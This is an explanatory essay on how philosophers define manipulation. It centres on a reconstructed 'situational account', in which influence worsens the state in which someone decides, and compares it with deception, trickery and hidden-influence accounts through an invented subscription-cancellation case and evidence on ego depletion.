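# Defining manipulation as steering people into states where they choose badly

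## What a definition of manipulation has to settle

Manipulation is a way for a person, firm or government to influence what someone else does. Philosophers usually place it between rational persuasion and coercion, which are easier to define. In rational persuasion, someone offers you reasons and leaves you to weigh them. In coercion, someone uses force or threatens a penalty so heavy that no one could reasonably expect you to refuse. Much ordinary influence, such as flattery, guilt trips, nagging or a countdown clock on a shop's website, fits neither description. People usually use the word "manipulation" to criticise some of this middle ground, but they disagree about how much of it the word covers and what exactly the criticism is.

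The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with Irving, who has failed to argue Tonya out of a plan and is unwilling to force her. It lists ten other tactics he could use, including charming her, exaggerating the advantages of what he wants, making her feel guilty, nagging her, getting her to doubt her own judgment, and letting her know that he will sulk. All ten could reasonably be called manipulation, but they work differently. Exaggeration gives Tonya false beliefs about the facts, while nagging wears her down without changing those beliefs. A definition should identify what the tactics have in common, but Felicia Ackerman and, more recently, Shlomo Cohen hold that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions fits every case.

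Defining manipulation as influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion does not help much. As Jongepier and Klenk point out in *Online manipulation* (2022), that definition requires clear accounts of persuasion and coercion, which philosophers do not really have. It is also too broad. Someone who wears a good suit to a job interview is trying to make an impression, and the suit is weak evidence of what they are usually like, but hardly anyone would call wearing it manipulative.

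The border between manipulation and coercion is also unclear. In *Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks we can fairly speak of coercion when an employer threatens to fire you unless you work on Saturdays. Irving's threat to sulk also penalizes refusal, but it is on the list of manipulative tactics. Perhaps the two threats differ only in how severe the penalty is.

One of the main disagreements about manipulation is whether all of it is essentially something like deception. Sunstein follows standard definitions in treating a lie as a statement that the speaker does not believe and wants someone else to believe. Deception is broader, since a person can deliberately cause a false belief without saying anything false. An airline that advertises a ticket at "just $199" and doesn't mention another $100 in fees has deceived its customers without lying.

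### Which influences, and what is wrong with them

A theory of manipulation has to answer two questions that are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them the identification question (which influences are manipulative?) and the evaluation question (when is manipulation wrong, and why?). The answers constrain each other. If manipulation is every influence other than persuasion and coercion, and it is always wrong, then nobody may ever influence anyone except by persuasion or, where it is justified, coercion. Few people would accept that, so one of the two claims has to be rejected.

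Sunstein thinks we should say what manipulation is before we judge it, rather than make wrongness part of the word's meaning, as it is with "cruel". A doctor, he thinks, might be right to manipulate a patient out of a dangerous habit. Jongepier and Klenk report a further objection to building wrongness into the meaning, from the philosopher Allen Wood. Calling social media manipulative seems to explain something about what is wrong with it, but it would explain nothing if "manipulative" simply meant "wrongly influential".

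Most philosophers also reject the view that manipulation is always wrong. If Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city and Irving, her interrogator, tricks her into revealing where it is, it is hard to condemn him. A common position is that manipulation always counts against an act but that other considerations can outweigh it. Another is that there is only a presumption against manipulation, which some situations cancel. On this view, a feint in a football match is not even slightly wrong.

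*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two independent reasons why manipulation can be wrong. It fails to respect a person's autonomy, and it replaces their choice with that of an outsider who probably knows their life less well. The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues instead that manipulation is never wrong as such, and that when it seems wrong, it has infringed some other right.

### Ana and the subscription

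An invented case makes the competing definitions easier to compare. Ana has a subscription she no longer uses. One day at noon she decides to cancel it. The firm would rather keep her, and it has four ways to try:

(a) It tells her that leaving now costs a €60 exit fee, which is a lie.

(b) It places a cue on the cancellation page that draws her towards "keep my plan" without her noticing.

(c) It nags her openly, asking again and again whether she is sure.

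(d) It lets her cancel only by phone, late at night, after a long wait.

Suppose that each of these works and Ana goes on paying.

On the *deception account*, manipulation works by causing false beliefs, so the invented fee is a clear case. The wider *trickery account* also includes causing faulty desires, emotions or attention. It therefore covers the unnoticed cue if the cue fixes Ana's attention on the wrong thing, and the nagging if it makes her feel guilty for no good reason.

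On other accounts, an influence is manipulative when it bypasses or impairs Ana's capacity to weigh reasons. The cue she never notices bypasses that capacity, and a long wait on the phone at midnight plausibly impairs it.

On the *situational account*, the firm manipulates Ana if it puts her in circumstances where she decides worse than she otherwise would. The late-night phone line is the model case. By the time someone answers, she is tired and out of patience, and she drops a plan she made with a clear head, although the firm has told her nothing false.

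The situational account is a reconstruction from the work of several writers, none of whom is responsible for that wording. Ana's *deciding state* is the condition she is in when she chooses, including her time, fatigue, mood, attention, company and surroundings.

The term "situational manipulation" can also cause confusion, because the philosopher Robert Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, uses it differently, to mean changing a person's options or the rules they act under. In his example, taken from Joel Rudinow, a man called Smith wants a night in a psychiatric clinic. When the admitting officer turns him away, Smith stages a scene on top of a water tower, and the police bring him back and suggest that the clinic admit him. Smith has fooled the police but not the admitting officer, who had heard the plan in advance and now has no workable alternative to admitting him. Noggle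 compares what happens to the police to a trick and what happens to the admitting officer to a trap. Nothing suggests that the admitting officer is thinking any less clearly than before.

Ana's phone line stops her from cancelling in two ways. It takes an hour, which she would lose however fresh she felt, and it leaves her tired by the end. Changing the example separates the two. If the line opened at noon and the wait were just as long, the firm would mainly have made cancelling take more time. If she could cancel with one click, but the button only worked after midnight, cancelling would take little effort and the main obstacle would be the late hour, which is what the situational account is about.

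The firm that nags is a hard case for nearly every definition, because it hides nothing and need not leave Ana with a false belief or a misplaced emotion. Many philosophers therefore treat pressure that stops short of coercion as a separate form of manipulation. This fits the cases but doesn't explain why pressure and trickery are both called manipulation.

### Arranging other people's choices

The phone line is realistic. UChicago News' *How much can you ‘nudge’ for good?*, a report of a talk by the economist Richard Thaler, describes a newspaper that signs readers up with one click but makes them call during limited hours to cancel. Since 1 October 2026, New York City has required firms to make subscriptions as easy to cancel as to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*, 2026).

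The newspaper and city examples both involve *choice architecture*, the way someone arranges and presents options to the person choosing. *Choice Architecture*, by Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, gives the standard illustration, in which a director of school food services finds that children eat more of whatever is at eye level or at the beginning or end of the line. She has to put the food somewhere, so she must decide what to do with this knowledge.

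If she puts the fruit at eye level so that the children will eat better, she is using a *nudge*, a change in how options are arranged that predictably shifts behaviour without removing any option or changing the incentives much. The best-known real example is enrolling employees in a retirement plan by default while letting them opt out. The boundaries of the idea are unclear. Hansen (2016), in *The Definition of Nudge and Libertarian Paternalism*, notes that Thaler and Sunstein do not count taxes as nudges, though Sunstein has counted a five-cent charge for a plastic bag. When Mayor Michael Bloomberg called New York's limit on large sodas a nudge, Thaler replied that a ban is the opposite of one. Hansen's own definition emphasises that a nudge works by using the biases, habits and mental limits that keep people from acting rationally in their own declared interests.

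Defenders of nudging often argue that options have to be arranged somehow, so choosing an arrangement deliberately can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good reply. Some bumping is inevitable in a crowded subway car, but that doesn't entitle a passenger to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes.

Thaler and Sunstein call the unhelpful kind of arrangement "sludge", meaning friction that keeps people from doing what they set out to do. Online, the more common term is *dark pattern*, an interface design that steers users toward choices that serve the provider and that they might not otherwise make. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) gives the example of a shop falsely claiming that a product is almost sold out. The deception account easily explains this example, because the claim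 is a lie. But the term also covers a cancellation page buried six menus deep, which may contain no false statement, and the competing accounts would explain the two designs quite differently.

A *recommender system* is software that selects and ranks what each user sees, such as the posts in a social media feed or the next video in a queue. Sunstein describes one that predicts which videos each user is most likely to click on, whether they concern tennis, immigration or the latest conspiracy theory. It builds a personal feed to maximise *engagement*, which is measured user behaviour such as clicks, shares and viewing time. Some users, many of them teenagers, seem to become addicted. This is the first in a list of cases, and Sunstein asks which of them are manipulative. It is harder to judge than the cafeteria because the software tailors its selection to each user and may well be offering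 them exactly what they feel like watching.

### What depends on the answer

In November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, on which Parliament and Council have yet to take positions. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10(1) would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The word "manipulate" adds nothing here if all manipulation is deception, but if the situational account is right, it could cover a phone line that is merely open at hours when people tend to choose badly. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026) that the proposal also recognises that personal circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make a consumer vulnerable.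 This goes some way towards taking account of the state in which people decide, but the circumstances must be grave enough to impair judgment, and a long evening spent on hold would probably not qualify.

Researchers also need a definition to know what to measure. Sunstein opens his book with a 2012 experiment in which Facebook's data scientists altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. Users who were shown fewer posts with positive words went on to write fewer positive posts, and those shown fewer with negative words wrote fewer negative ones. On the deception account, this is little evidence of manipulation unless the altered feed gave people a false idea of how their friends were doing. The evidence seems stronger on the trickery account, where an unwarranted shift in emotion can be enough. On the situational account it is incomplete, because the experiment showed that the feed changed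 people's state but did not measure whether anyone then made a worse decision.

The definition also determines what software designers must do to avoid manipulating users. A designer told not to deceive users can check whether the statements on the screen are true. One told not to influence them covertly has to disclose the influence. One told not to put them in states where they choose badly has to consider how late it is and how long the user has been scrolling, and also needs to measure whether the resulting choices serve the user, which is much harder than counting clicks.

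### Where the accounts come apart

Calling a choice "worse" requires a standard. At noon Ana wants to cancel, but at midnight she wants to go to bed and may even feel some affection for the shows she hasn't watched. To say she chooses worse at midnight, we need a reason to judge that choice by what she wanted at noon. The literature on nudges has wavered over a similar point. Hansen records that in 2003 Thaler and Sunstein wanted to measure whether people were better off "as objectively as possible", and that in their later book *Nudge* they left the judgment to the choosers themselves. Any view on which manipulation makes choices or reasoning worse faces this difficulty, and it is especially serious for the situational account, which depends so heavily on the standard.

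The accounts disagree more sharply about whether manipulation can be open. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as *hidden influence*, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. On this definition, neither the phone line nor the nagging is manipulative, since Ana knows what the firm is doing. Jongepier and Klenk observe that people complain about manipulative advertising while they are looking at it. If manipulation had to be hidden, these people would be misunderstanding the word. Defenders of the definition can answer that such open pressure is mild coercion, or that people can know about a firm's methods in general without recognizing them at the moment they work.

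A definition also has to settle whether manipulation requires intent. The firm may not have designed the long wait, but just never hired enough staff. The philosopher Marcia Baron notes that it would sound odd to apologise for manipulating someone without meaning to, which suggests that manipulation requires some intent. On her view, though, it is enough to want your way and be reckless about how you get it, even without a plan to lead the other person astray. An understaffed cancellation line that happens to save the firm money might meet that description. Software that keeps whichever layout holds users longest is a harder case, because it may be that nobody wanted that particular effect.

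Ordinary temptation is the hardest case for the situational account. In a talk on why carbon should have a price, Thaler said that people consume too much of anything free, and offered a wedding with an open bar as proof. The couple have put their guests in a situation where many of them will choose worse than they would at home. The guests can see this happening, and no one calls the couple manipulators. Yet the firm with the midnight phone line can be described in the same terms. It may matter that the guests came for the party, or that the couple gain nothing when guests drink too much, but neither fact is about how well anyone is choosing.

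## The situational account: making someone's choices worse by changing the conditions of choice

In an example from Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Jack and his partner Jill are deciding whose family to visit over the holidays. Jill is already worried that her employer may be planning lay-offs, and Jack reminds her of this because he expects to get his way more easily once she is anxious. Unlike the couple who pay for their guests' open bar, Jack gains from the other person's poor judgment.

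Most people would call that manipulative, even though Jack says nothing false, doesn't threaten Jill, and doesn't take away any of her options. If the lay-offs are a real danger, her worry is also reasonable. But Jack changes the state in which she has to argue with him. Noggle explains the case through attention: anxiety focuses Jill on her job, which has nothing to do with the decision. That probably explains part of the case. But Jill could know that her job is irrelevant and still give in because she is too rattled to keep arguing. Jack would still have manipulated her, and the situational account most directly explains how.

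The account also explains some everyday precautions. People sleep on a big decision, eat before they go to the supermarket, or refuse to sign anything on the day of the sales pitch. They expect to know the same facts either way, but to use them less well when they are tired, hungry, or under pressure. A salesman who pushes for a signature before the customer has slept on it is trying to defeat this precaution, and he can do so without saying anything false. Nagging may work in a similar way, by wearing people down, which would explain why people call it manipulation, as they do subtler tactics.

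### Where the idea comes from

The writers who come closest to this account were mostly trying to answer other questions. In 1978, Rudinow began by proposing that people manipulate others by deception, by pressure or by "playing on a supposed weakness". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he then decided that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a weakness that he thinks will leave the target unable to resist, so his final definition mentions only deception and weakness. Because the weakness need only be "supposed", a manipulator can be wrong about it and still count as trying to manipulate. The situational account adds that a weakness can be temporary and that the manipulator may produce it.

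Patrick Todd (2013), in his encyclopedia entry *Manipulation*, suspects that manipulators need some special knowledge of the target's situation or psychology. That would explain why wearing cologne on a date doesn't seem manipulative, since the wearer relies only on what attracts people in general. Jack clearly has such knowledge, because he knows about Jill's job. The firm with the midnight phone line may not, because all it knows is that people get tired. Anyone who thinks the firm manipulates Ana must accept that general knowledge can be enough.

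Rudinow's best-known example, in which Smith makes a scene on a water tower, fits the situational account badly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, Smith's target is a psychiatrist whose hospital requires her to admit anyone the police bring in as suicidal. Smith has made her options bad, but she chooses well among them, and she would still admit him after a night's sleep and a week to think in a quiet office.

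In 1996 Noggle declined to call this manipulation and suggested "maneuvering" instead. He compared it to herding cattle, and manipulation to riding a horse. By 2021 he accepted the word for such cases, calling them "situational manipulation". Joseph Raz's view is closer to Noggle's earlier one. Raz holds that manipulation leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Despite its name, the situational account agrees with Raz here. What Smith does to the psychiatrist is therefore situational manipulation in Noggle's later sense, but it falls outside the account.

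Much of the older work on situations is about cases like the psychiatrist's. In 1973 the sociologists Donald Warwick and Herbert Kelman separated "environmental" from "psychic" manipulation, a distinction that medical ethicists then adopted. The political scientist William Riker's *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986) is about what he called heresthetic, or "structuring the world so you can win". In one of his cases, an aviation club has to decide which planes to lease, and its chairman arranges the votes so that his own favourite wins. Riker sees nothing wrong with this, because any order of voting would have favoured some plane. Whether or not he is right, the members aren't voting any less sensibly than usual. Gerrymandering, another of Riker's topics, can change who wins without anyone voting differently.

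Politicians can combine this kind of engineering with a tactic closer to what the situational account describes. The political theorist Andrew Sabl, whom Noggle discusses, describes teams of politicians who release "colossal amounts of information" about procedure and then offer a biased summary of it. The audience still has all its options and may have heard nothing false before the summary, but it is too bewildered to follow how the politicians are getting their way.

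In 2014 the philosopher Anne Barnhill distinguished manipulation that changes a person's attitudes directly from manipulation that works on them indirectly, because it alters the person's options "or changes the situation she's in". The indirect kind needs dividing again, because the situational account covers only changes to the situation. Barnhill doesn't hold this account, since her definition requires the manipulator to influence beliefs, desires or emotions directly.

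The closest source is a 2014 article by the philosopher Michael Cholbi about *ego depletion*, the supposed loss of willpower after a person has used it. *Manipulation, character, and ego depletion* (Brooks, 2017) sets out Cholbi's argument in detail. A person who has spent an hour resisting temptations and making decisions finds the next temptation harder to resist. Someone who knows this can order the person's choices so that the important one comes when resistance is low. Cholbi calls this "ambient manipulation" because the surroundings influence the choice and the manipulator doesn't need to be present.

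His example is a supermarket shopper who has decided, after weighing everything, to avoid chocolate and cigarettes, and has no trouble walking past them on arrival. The shop puts them at the checkout, which the shopper reaches after an hour of comparing prices, recipes and nutrition labels. By then, "I'm tired and I need some sugar" seems a good enough reason to buy chocolate, though the same shopper would reject it on another day.

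Brooks objects that if depletion makes it hard to will anything, a depleted shopper should find it hard both to buy chocolate and to refuse it. Cholbi fills this gap by supposing that depletion also produces new desires, which keep people from recognising what they had judged best. The shopper needs such a desire because buying chocolate takes a little effort. Ana needs no new desire, because she goes on paying for her subscription if she is too tired to do anything about it.

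Brooks mainly objects that Cholbi leaves too little room for character. On Aristotle's view, a temperate person doesn't want the cigarettes, so they won't buy any, however tired they are. Brooks may be right about that, but the supermarket's display still pays for itself if enough other customers give in.

### Closing options, worsening the state, and waiting

"Changing someone's situation" can mean several things. Suppose Ana's firm rewrites its contract so that nobody may leave before the end of the year. Ana loses an option, but she may still choose flawlessly among the rest. With the button that works only after midnight, she keeps all her options but has to use them when she is in a worse state.

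Finally, suppose the firm lets people cancel at any hour, and Ana happens to call late one evening, exhausted after a bad day at work. The agent offers her a two-year deal that she would have dismissed in the morning. The agent is taking advantage of a bad state that the firm did nothing to cause. This may be just as wrong as the midnight button, but "exploitation" seems a better word for it, and the situational account doesn't cover it unless we widen it.

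Manipulators often both wait for a moment of weakness and make the weakness worse. Noggle's 1996 list of manipulative acts includes Satan tempting Christ, who is fasting in the wilderness. Satan didn't cause the fast, so in one way he has only waited for a good moment. But he also reminds Christ that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread, which makes the hunger harder to ignore.

Timing is the hardest thing to classify. A salesman who phones people only at ten in the evening chooses when they have to decide, though he doesn't make them tired. The firm with the midnight button likewise controls when Ana decides but not when she gets sleepy. So the account has to cover moving a decision to a time when someone is in a bad state, as well as putting them in that state. It then covers the salesman if he would otherwise have called at noon. It doesn't cover a lender who keeps ordinary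 hours and makes most of his money from desperate customers, because he neither made them desperate nor changed when they decide.

### The account as a set of conditions

Put together, these points give the following definition. It is a reconstruction, and none of the writers above has endorsed it. A steerer, meaning whoever does the influencing, manipulates a chooser when four conditions hold:

1. *Baseline.* Without the steerer's action, the chooser would have made the decision in a different deciding state.
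2. *Move.* The steerer's action causes the chooser to decide in the new state, or makes that more likely.
3. *Drop.* Given the same options and the same information, the chooser tends to decide worse in the new state than in the baseline state.
4. *Gain or disregard.* The steerer gains from the drop, or doesn't care whether it happens.

The baseline is the least settled part of the account. One alternative would be to compare people's actual choices with the ones they would make in good conditions. The political theorist James Fishkin does something similar for political messages. As Noggle reports his view, a message is manipulative if it is meant to change people's views in a way they wouldn't accept after thinking about it "on the basis of good conditions". This would be very demanding as a general standard for the states in which people make choices. Hardly anyone buys groceries while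 rested, unhurried and undistracted, so every shop would risk counting as manipulative.

A more modest baseline is what would otherwise have happened, but this can be unclear. The firm has to open its phone line at some hours, and it may only ever have opened it at night. Ana had decided to cancel at noon, so we can use her plan as the baseline. For customers without a plan, we could use the conditions under which the firm lets people sign up. New York's rule that cancelling must be as easy as subscribing makes a similar comparison, though it compares effort rather than how well people judge.

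The third condition excludes the psychiatrist, whose options changed, and the lie about Ana's exit fee, which changes her information. Excluding the lie is a problem for anyone who offers the account as a complete definition, because a profitable lie to a customer is a very clear case of manipulation. They could count a false belief as another bad state, but the account would then include the deception account and lose most of its distinct content. It is more defensible to claim that worsening someone's state is one way to manipulate them and deceiving them is another. Many defenders of the pressure view make a similarly limited claim about pressure.

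The conditions include "tends to" because a tired Ana may still cancel. In that case the firm has tried to manipulate her and failed. The conditions do not specify what makes one choice worse than another.

The fourth condition might separate the open bar from the phone line, though a couple who pay for unlimited drink arguably disregard the effects. A firm that profits from the drop without realising it also meets the condition as worded, so people who think manipulation requires intent will want a stricter one.

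### An economic model with the same structure

In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2004) model addiction in a way that separates states of choice in much the same way. They reject, for addicts, the idea that what people choose is the best evidence of what they prefer. Economic theory often relies on this idea, which implies that a smoker who buys cigarettes must want them more than the money. Their model starts from three premises: addicts' drug use is often a mistake, past use makes a person sensitive to cues in the environment that trigger the mistake, and addicts understand this about themselves and try to manage it.

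In Bernheim and Rangel's model, a cue can tip a person into a "hot" mode. *Bernheim and Rangel (2004) on Cues and Addiction* (2015), an outline of the article, says that someone in this mode consumes the substance whatever their preferences are. Whether a cue has this effect depends partly on how much the person has consumed before, so a display of cigarettes may have no effect on one shopper and do great harm to another. An early version of the theory, Bernheim and Rangel's *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* (2002), explains that the cue leads the brain to represent the decision incompletely, without changing the person's underlying preferences.

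This matches the first three conditions closely. The calm state is the baseline, the cue produces the move, and the mistaken use is the drop. Because the person's preferences don't change, they provide a standard for calling the choice a mistake. The model doesn't require anyone to do the steering. A bar that a drinker passes on the way home can be a cue without anyone intending it. If a shop puts cigarettes beside the till because ex-smokers buy them there, the fourth condition holds too.

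The premise that addicts know their own weaknesses matters for the rival accounts. An ex-smoker may understand exactly what a shop's cigarette display does to her and take a longer route to avoid it. If the shop then moves the display to the only exit, it makes her precaution useless without hiding anything from her or misleading her.

A later model extends the idea beyond drugs. In *A foundation for cue-triggered behavior*, a "hot" self and a "cold" self decide together, and a cue gives the hot self more weight. The article cites experiments in which cues reversed people's choices about risk, other people, and whether to have something now or later. It also suggests that marketers could use the model. But the two selves can have different preferences, which makes it harder to call a choice a mistake. One of the article's examples is a picture of a starving child that makes people want to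 donate. If they give more than they would have on cold reflection, we need a reason to side with the cold self before we can say they chose worse.

### How a change of hours produces mistakes

A small calculation shows how a firm could profit from all this without lying to anyone. The numbers are invented. Suppose 1,000 subscribers have each decided to cancel, and count it as an error if one of them tries and ends up still subscribed. In a calm state people make this error 5% of the time, and in a bad state, such as exhaustion, 50% of the time. At first only 10% of them make the attempt in the bad state. The overall error rate is

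0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 50% = 9.5%.

The firm then moves its cancellation hours to late evening, and the share who try in the bad state rises to 40%:

0.60 × 5% + 0.40 × 50% = 23%.

The number of people who fail to cancel rises from 95 to 230. At €10 a month each, the 135 extra subscribers bring in €1,350 a month. The firm has changed only how often people decide when calm and how often they decide when exhausted. Every statement on its website is as true as before, and no individual has become worse at deciding in either state.

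The rise in the error rate equals the rise in the share of decisions made in the bad state, multiplied by the gap between the two states' error rates. Here that is 30 percentage points times 0.45, or 13.5 points. A salesman who could call people only when they were in the bad state would raise the error rate further, to 50%.

The example also shows why a victim may be unable to prove that the firm caused her failure. Of the 230 people who fail under the new hours, 95 could be expected to fail under the old ones. The firm has caused more than half of the failures, but nobody can say which, and Ana may not know whether hers is one of them.

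### Do people really choose worse when tired?

The calculation depends on the gap between 5% and 50%. If exhausted people decide almost as well as rested ones, the firm gains very little by moving the hours and, on the situational account, is hardly manipulating anyone. So the account needs evidence of such a gap, and Cholbi's has not held up well.

According to the theory of ego depletion, introduced in psychology in 1998, self-control draws on a limited resource that even a short effort can run down. Hundreds of experiments seemed to support it. Then groups of laboratories began to run the same experiment and pool their results. The Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Self-Control as Limited Resource* describes an early attempt with 24 laboratories and 2,141 participants. People pressed a button when a word on the screen contained the letter "e", and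 those in the depletion group had to hold back if the "e" was near a vowel. Holding back was supposed to use up self-control, but the project found no effect.

Defenders of the theory objected that the task wasn't typical of depletion research. For *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) therefore asked experts in the field which tasks would test the theory fairly. Vohs had co-written one of the criticisms of the earlier project. Some of the 36 laboratories had people cross out letters in a text under easier or harder instructions, then timed how long they kept trying to solve impossible puzzles. Others had people write a story, with or without awkward restrictions, then answer questions that needed careful estimation.

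Across 3,531 participants, the two groups' average scores differed by only 0.06 standard deviations (*d* = 0.06). If scores follow a bell curve, someone from the depleted group would do worse than someone from the other group about 52% of the time. The data were four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one of roughly the size the team had specified in advance. The planned analysis left out 30% of participants, mostly for mistakes on the task or reasons such as not being native speakers. With everyone included, *d* rose only to 0.08. Another joint project, *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), found a statistically significant effect in 1,775 people, but it was also very small (*d* = 0.10).

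In the results of Vohs and colleagues, the effect seemed larger among participants who said they were more fatigued, which suggested that a better experiment would tire people more. Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, made the first task much harder and longer. Their participants spent 30 to 40 minutes on a test in which they had to look away from something that naturally draws the eye, then did a second task that required them to hold back a response. Across 14 samples with a total of 2,078 people, *d* was between 0.31 and 0.35, with almost no variation between samples. With an effect of this size, a tired participant would do worse than a fresh one about 59% of the time.

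The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, accepts this result and thinks it shows ordinary mental fatigue, which researchers have studied for over a century. He also cites evidence from outside the laboratory that doctors prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics at the end of a long day and that medical staff are less likely to clean their hands at the end of a 12-hour shift. These decisions matter, and they get worse by the profession's own standards. But they are weaker evidence about cause, because late patients and late hours differ from early ones in other ways besides how tired the staff are.

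The better results don't make the older ones reliable. Inzlicht says that claims about short efforts and impulse buying, among others, need to be retested from scratch, and he estimates that a study using the longer task would need about 320 participants. It's unclear whether the better results apply to Cholbi's shopper. An hour in a supermarket is longer than the task Dang and colleagues used, but choosing pasta is much less demanding.

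Even real fatigue has a far smaller effect than the one in the invented example. Suppose people make an error whenever their performance falls below a fixed level, which happens 5% of the time when they are rested. If fatigue lowers performance by a third of a standard deviation, as in the 2025 experiments, the error rate rises to about 9.4%. Moving the share of tired customers from 10% to 40% would then raise total errors from 5.4% to 6.8%. This is a rough conversion from a laboratory test of attention, and fatigue may affect choices about money differently. Still, a firm with a million customers might think the extra 1.4 percentage points well worth having, even though any one customer would hardly notice the added risk.

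Fatigue may matter more for Ana than these figures suggest. Inzlicht describes tired people as less willing to make an effort rather than less able. *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, a first-person defence of the original theory, also describes people as saving their remaining energy. It compares this to tired muscles, which can perform as well as fresh ones if someone offers enough money. If so, tired people should give up most readily when little seems to be at stake, so they would tend to put off dealing with a subscription of €10 a month.

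The evidence on strong feelings is harder to apply. Bernheim and Rangel cite support from psychology, neuroscience and clinical practice for the view that cues trigger mistakes in addicts, and addiction is probably the best-supported example of a state in which people choose badly. The wider experiments on cues show that people choose differently after seeing one, but not that they choose worse. None of the depletion experiments put people under a deadline, so they don't support worries about countdown clocks. Those worries have to rest on tests of time pressure in online shops.

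### Inside the mind or outside it

The philosopher Claudia Mills would object to the account. She distinguishes two ways of getting people to do something: altering the external, objective features of their choice, or altering its internal, subjective features. She prefers to keep the word "manipulation" for certain objectionable cases of the second. This fits her view that manipulators offer bad reasons disguised as good ones. Smith gives the psychiatrist a good and undisguised reason to admit him, since the police are at the desk and the rules are clear.

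That seems right about the psychiatrist, but it is less clear that Mills's line excludes the midnight button. The opening hours are an external feature of Ana's choice, but the firm changes them because of their effect on an internal one, her tiredness. Jack's remark about the lay-offs is also external, and its only purpose is to make Jill anxious.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more general doubt about sorting cases this way. When Irving threatens to end his friendship with Tonya, he changes her options, because she can no longer do as she likes and keep him as a friend. Yet the threat affects her mind at least as directly as anything Iago does to Othello. And one of Iago's most effective moves is to leave a handkerchief where it will arouse Othello's suspicions, which clearly changes the outside world.

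Mills could give up the distinction between inside and outside and still reject the situational account. On her definition, a manipulator has to offer a bad reason that looks like a good one. The firm doesn't offer Ana any reason at midnight. It just lets her be tired, and Mills could call this a shabby way to treat a customer without calling it manipulation.

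## Manipulation as deception, trickery or hidden influence

Mills belongs to a large group of philosophers who think that manipulators have to mislead people, or at least hide something from them. Their best example is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*. Iago convinces Othello, a general, that Othello's wife, Desdemona, is sleeping with his lieutenant, Cassio. The accusation is false, but Othello kills her because of it. Almost everyone agrees that Iago manipulates Othello, so a definition should explain how.

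On the narrowest view in the group, Iago manipulates Othello by deceiving him. In *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the political theorist Robert Goodin proposed asking whether an influence is deceptive and whether it goes against the target's "putative will", roughly what we can presume the target wants. Iago's influence meets both conditions, since Othello has no wish to kill a faithful wife. So does the lie about Ana's exit fee. The second condition excludes harmless deceptions such as a surprise party, because the guest of honour would presumably have been glad to come. It is less helpful when a doctor exaggerates the dangers of smoking to a patient, if the patient has wanted to quit for years but also wants a cigarette.

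Like the airline with the $199 ticket, Iago often deceives without lying. Cassio does have Desdemona's handkerchief, for example, but not for the reason Othello thinks. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* uses "paltering" for misleading people with true statements, and Goodin's test has to count that as deception too.

### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Noggle suspected in 1996 that philosophers had written so little about manipulation because they assumed it was always deception and so needed no separate moral analysis. One of his counterexamples is a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly agreed to pay attention only when he stepped towards the door. He was soon lecturing from the hallway. If the students only conditioned him, they changed what he wanted to do without giving him a false belief.

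Noggle proposes that our beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals, and that acting manipulatively means trying to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions further from those ideals. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that matter for the decision at hand. So a charity manipulates its donors if it doesn't mention how much of its income goes on salaries, as does anyone who buries an important fact among many trivial ones. Desires should match what a person thinks there is most reason to do, unlike Skinner's desire to stand in the hallway. Emotions should fit the facts. In another of Noggle's examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. It would be appropriate for Peter to feel some regret, but Paul, who dislikes Mary, tries to make him angry with her.

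Noggle's account explains more of what Iago does than either the deception account or the situational account can, because it counts both Othello's false belief and his rage as faults that Iago deliberately produces. With the same misleading evidence, a calm Othello might still have concluded after a week's thought that his marriage was over. His rage helps explain why he kills Desdemona instead of leaving her. The deception account explains the false belief but leaves out the rage. The situational account can explain the harm done by the rage, but it leaves out the false belief because it compares decisions that people make with the same information.

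Noggle measures these faults by the manipulator's own ideals. He compares manipulation to lying. People who repeat a false rumour they believe are not lying, and on his view people who frighten you about a danger they really fear are not manipulating you. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* lists this parallel as one of the view's attractions, because it might explain why manipulation is normally wrong. Others, including the philosopher Jason Hanna, think the fault must be real, whatever the manipulator believes. They would say that a sincere demagogue who starts a baseless panic is manipulating the crowd. Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent here, which seems right.

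Mills's 1995 account of bad reasons disguised as good ones also depends on what the manipulator thinks, because the manipulator has to know that the reasons are bad. The reasons must be disguised as well, so a friend who admits to having no good argument but begs you to come anyway isn't manipulating you on this account. The political theorist Keith Dowding has proposed a related rule that people in democratic debate should not appeal to reasons they don't accept or to emotions they don't share. Iago constantly breaks this rule. But it may be too strict, since it would also stop an atheist from openly quoting scripture to a believer.

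### Influence that people don't notice

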